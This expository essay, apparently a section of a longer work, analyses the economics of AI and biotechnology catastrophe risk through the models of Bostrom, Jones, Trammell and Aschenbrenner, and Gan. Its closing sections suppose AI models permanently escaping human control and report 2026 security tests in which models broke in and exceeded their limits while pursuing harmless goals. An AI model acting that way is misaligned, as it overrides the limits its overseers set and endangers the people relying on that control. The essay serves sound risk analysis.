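The two safeguards are about equally good while few people have the ability. As access spreads, more attempts get past the police, and a tenfold increase in access cancels a tenfold improvement in detection. The bottleneck limits the total risk to 10% however many people want to get through, but if it fails, all of them can get through at once. This is a reason to protect the few places that every attacker has to pass. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people don't own the machines themselves.

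Deterrence helps up to a point. If the threat of punishment would stop 80% of potential attackers, the risk from a million able people falls from 63% to 18%. Harsher punishment can't lower the risk further if the remaining 20% don't care what happens to them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable in this way.

He also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the overall risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5% or 10%. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the full number would have been enough and half would not. Devastating civilisation would take over a thousand attackers if a technology let each of them kill a million people, but only one attacker if it let a single person kill two billion. Since nobody knows where in this range a new technology would fall, the chance that halving the number of attackers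 would prevent devastation is small.

The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption and may change as access spreads. People who work for years to gain a dangerous skill may include a higher proportion of would-be attackers than the general population, or a lower one if laboratories screen their staff. Attacks may also not be independent, since one can inspire others.

More capable agents could amplify harms more than benefits. If they raised the number of people able to cause a disaster from 1,000 to a million, the annual chance of one would rise more than 600-fold. The benefits would probably grow far less, because the original thousand experts were already doing much of the most valuable work. In the Active Site trial, AI did not visibly enable many more people to build viruses in 2025, so this is a possible future rather than a measured trend.

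### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses a deliberately simple model to study how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. In the model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but each year of using it brings a probability δ (delta) that everyone dies. Society chooses the number of years, T, to use AI before stopping. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption forever.

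Whether rare catastrophes outweigh widespread gains depends on what a year of life is worth. Jones values one at about $250,000 in the United States, or roughly six times the average annual consumption of about $40,000. Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction. Another year of AI then brings an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption (1% of six years' worth) and a gain of 10%, so it is worth having. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss rises to 12%, which exceeds the gain, so society should not start using AI at all.

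As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with further growth. With a 1% risk, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain. How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing when γ is 1, but only half as much as the previous doubling when γ is 2.

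| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Two people can agree on AI's dangers and the growth it would bring, yet disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones adds that poor people have more reason than rich people to accept the risk, because extra consumption benefits them more.

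When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit. On a scale where a year of life today is worth 6, even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Doubling consumption raises wellbeing to 6.5, and doubling consumption again raises it to 6.75, while extinction would destroy all of it. If each gain in capability doubled both consumption and the chance of extinction, the expected harm would soon grow faster than the benefits.

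### Why longer lives change the answer

AI might also cure diseases. In a second model, Jones treats adopting AI as a single gamble and calculates the largest risk of extinction that would be worth taking. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10% and doubles life expectancy |
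|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, doubling life expectancy justifies a far larger risk than infinite wealth does. Someone who already lives well gains little from more consumption, but another hundred years of life is worth about as much as the first hundred. Jones says that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both change how long people can expect to live.

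The benefits of agents in medicine therefore matter much more to this decision than their benefits in office work. The case for accepting a large risk depends on how likely AI is to lengthen lives dramatically, and one drug in a Phase 3 trial is weak evidence that it will.

The model leaves out safety research, which could lower the risk and might make it better to wait. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people consider the chance of extinction much worse, because extinction would also prevent all future generations, so they would accept less risk than Jones's tables allow.

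### Can faster growth make the world safer?

In Jones's first model, the danger ends when society stops using AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a world that is already dangerous. They distinguish state risk, which comes from living with existing technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing new technology. Nuclear weapons create state risk for as long as they exist. An experiment that might go disastrously wrong creates transition risk.

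Suppose the world needs 50 years of progress at today's speed to become safe, and the state risk until then is 0.5% a year. The total chance of catastrophe is about 22%. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance falls to 12%. If progress stops, the risk continues every year, so a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

Now suppose that all the risk comes from 50 dangerous experiments, each with a 0.5% chance of ending in catastrophe. The total risk is again 22%, but speed makes no difference, because the world still has to get through all 50. If hurrying doubles each experiment's chance of catastrophe, the total rises to about 39%. If people stop experimenting, the remaining risk is zero.

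Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Existential risk could then rise as technology advances and later fall as people spend more on protection, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. This pattern depends on the same assumption that makes Jones cautious, which is that extra consumption loses its value quickly. A rich society then has little reason to risk its survival for more consumption and good reason to spend on safety. In their main model, civilisation has a chance of surviving forever only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1.

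A temporary acceleration may have only a small effect on long-run survival. In the paper's example, where the risk today is about 0.1% a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A later version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

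Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result does not transfer directly to AI agents, because it is about speeding up all technology equally. Agents may speed up dangerous work before protective work, and the order matters, as advocates of defensive acceleration argue. The main results also assume that governments respond well to risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if protection improves on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, the chance of long-run survival can fall to zero. They say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since tighter regulation is one of the main ways growth reduces risk in their model.

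In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's earlier draft, one critic cites Wei Dai's argument that safe advanced AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort. If so, slower growth gives safety researchers time to catch up.

### The cost of delay

People would also die while AI development was delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026) assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could cure ageing and raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. A person who wanted only to maximise expected years of life would then accept any risk of immediate death below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

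The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research reduces the risk over time, it can be better to wait. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, for someone who discounts future years of life by 3% a year:

| Annual reduction in risk from safety research | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
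|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 29 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense when the initial risk is high and safety research is slow but not useless. Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly, then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become a permanent ban.

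These calculations count only people alive today and treat years of life as interchangeable, so a world in which 96% of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years scores better than the present one. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that the calculations rest on assumptions that remove almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the perspective behind them as the whole truth, but thinks it's worth working out what one part of a complicated ethics implies.

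Even someone who counts only present lives can have reason to delay more capable AI. With eight billion people alive, a one-percentage-point risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay that reduced the risk by one point would therefore prevent more expected deaths than it allowed, even if AI would have prevented all 62 million deaths that year. AI would prevent far fewer at first, since new drugs need years of trials.

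The hardest part to estimate is how much a delay would improve safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI company whose 18-month rush to extremely capable AI has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. The company could instead put all its computing power into safety research first, then follow its original development path up to a year late. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so after a year's delay it would need only an eighth of that power, instead of half, to keep to the original pace, and could use the rest for more safety research.

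In Gan's scenario, this plan reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. But if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan can keep the monthly risk below his limit and finish within a year of the original date. Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan bases his numbers on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

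### Guesses and tiny probabilities

One objection to all these models is that their probabilities are guesses, and a model that is very sensitive to guesses can't guide policy. Jones says his annual risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", yet when γ is 1, using the higher risk changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none.

Jones's second model can show which disagreements about risk matter. It calculates the risk at which the decision changes, so it doesn't require an estimate of the actual danger. If γ is 2 and AI brings only faster growth, that threshold is about 5%, so someone who puts the risk at 0.01% should go ahead and someone who puts it at 50% should not. They need a more precise estimate only if theirs is close to the threshold. Developers who go ahead without estimating the risk are still acting as though it were low enough.

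Another objection is that vast losses can dominate a calculation however unlikely they are. Suppose the future could contain 10 million billion people. A policy with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving that future would save 10,000 lives on average, so it would rank above a policy certain to save 1,000 people today. Few people would accept that ranking, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from zero. An opponent could just as easily claim a one-in-a-trillion chance that the same policy destroys the future. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to accept the result of any such calculation.

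In Jones's model, concern for future generations doesn't automatically favour caution. If AI makes consumption infinite but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people give the future more weight. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises instead. With γ at 2, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case but raises it from 30% to 91% in the second.

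One reply to the fanaticism objection is to limit how much any outcome can count, for example by ignoring people who don't yet exist. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction then amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death. A simpler reply is that the probabilities under discussion often aren't tiny. Estimates that put the risk from AI at 1% or 10% may be wrong, but arguments based on them don't depend on multiplying an enormous loss by a minute probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety. Such investment is easier to defend than stopping AI altogether, because safety research costs much less than the benefits of AI are worth.

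### Misuse or misalignment?

Capable agents could lead to catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. The risk of misuse depends on how many people could use agents to cause a catastrophe and how many of them can be stopped. The risk of misalignment depends less on the number of users, because a million copies of one model probably share the same faults and so are closer to one independent chance of catastrophe than to a million.

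The number of models may matter more than how long each one stays in use. If each new model had an independent 1% chance of permanently escaping human control, the total chance would be about 10% after ten models and 63% after a hundred. As Gan assumes, keeping each model in use for longer would also add some risk, because it would have more opportunities to escape.

Progress on either misuse or misalignment can leave the other as large as before. Checks on users do little to prevent misalignment. Alignment research may not prevent much misuse either, because a model that faithfully follows its user's wishes would help a user who wanted to kill millions, unless its developer had made it refuse.

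The argument about speed applies differently to misuse and misalignment. Once dangerous skills are widespread, misuse is mostly a state risk, so faster progress can reduce it if that progress brings better protection. Misalignment involves more transition risk, because each stronger model may behave in new ways. Delay can reduce that risk if researchers use the time well. Competition makes delay harder, since a developer that expects a rival to go ahead has an incentive to accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. Bostrom (2019) describes a similar dilemma in the Manhattan Project. Faced with a 1% chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, its leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

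The break-ins during the 2026 security tests showed that models can exceed their limits while pursuing a harmless goal, but people were able to contain the damage. The break-ins don't establish how likely this behaviour is to cause something irreversible. An irreversible loss can also happen without a single dramatic event. *The Economics of p(doom)* also considers gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control little by little. Safeguards triggered only by an obvious attack or escape could miss it.
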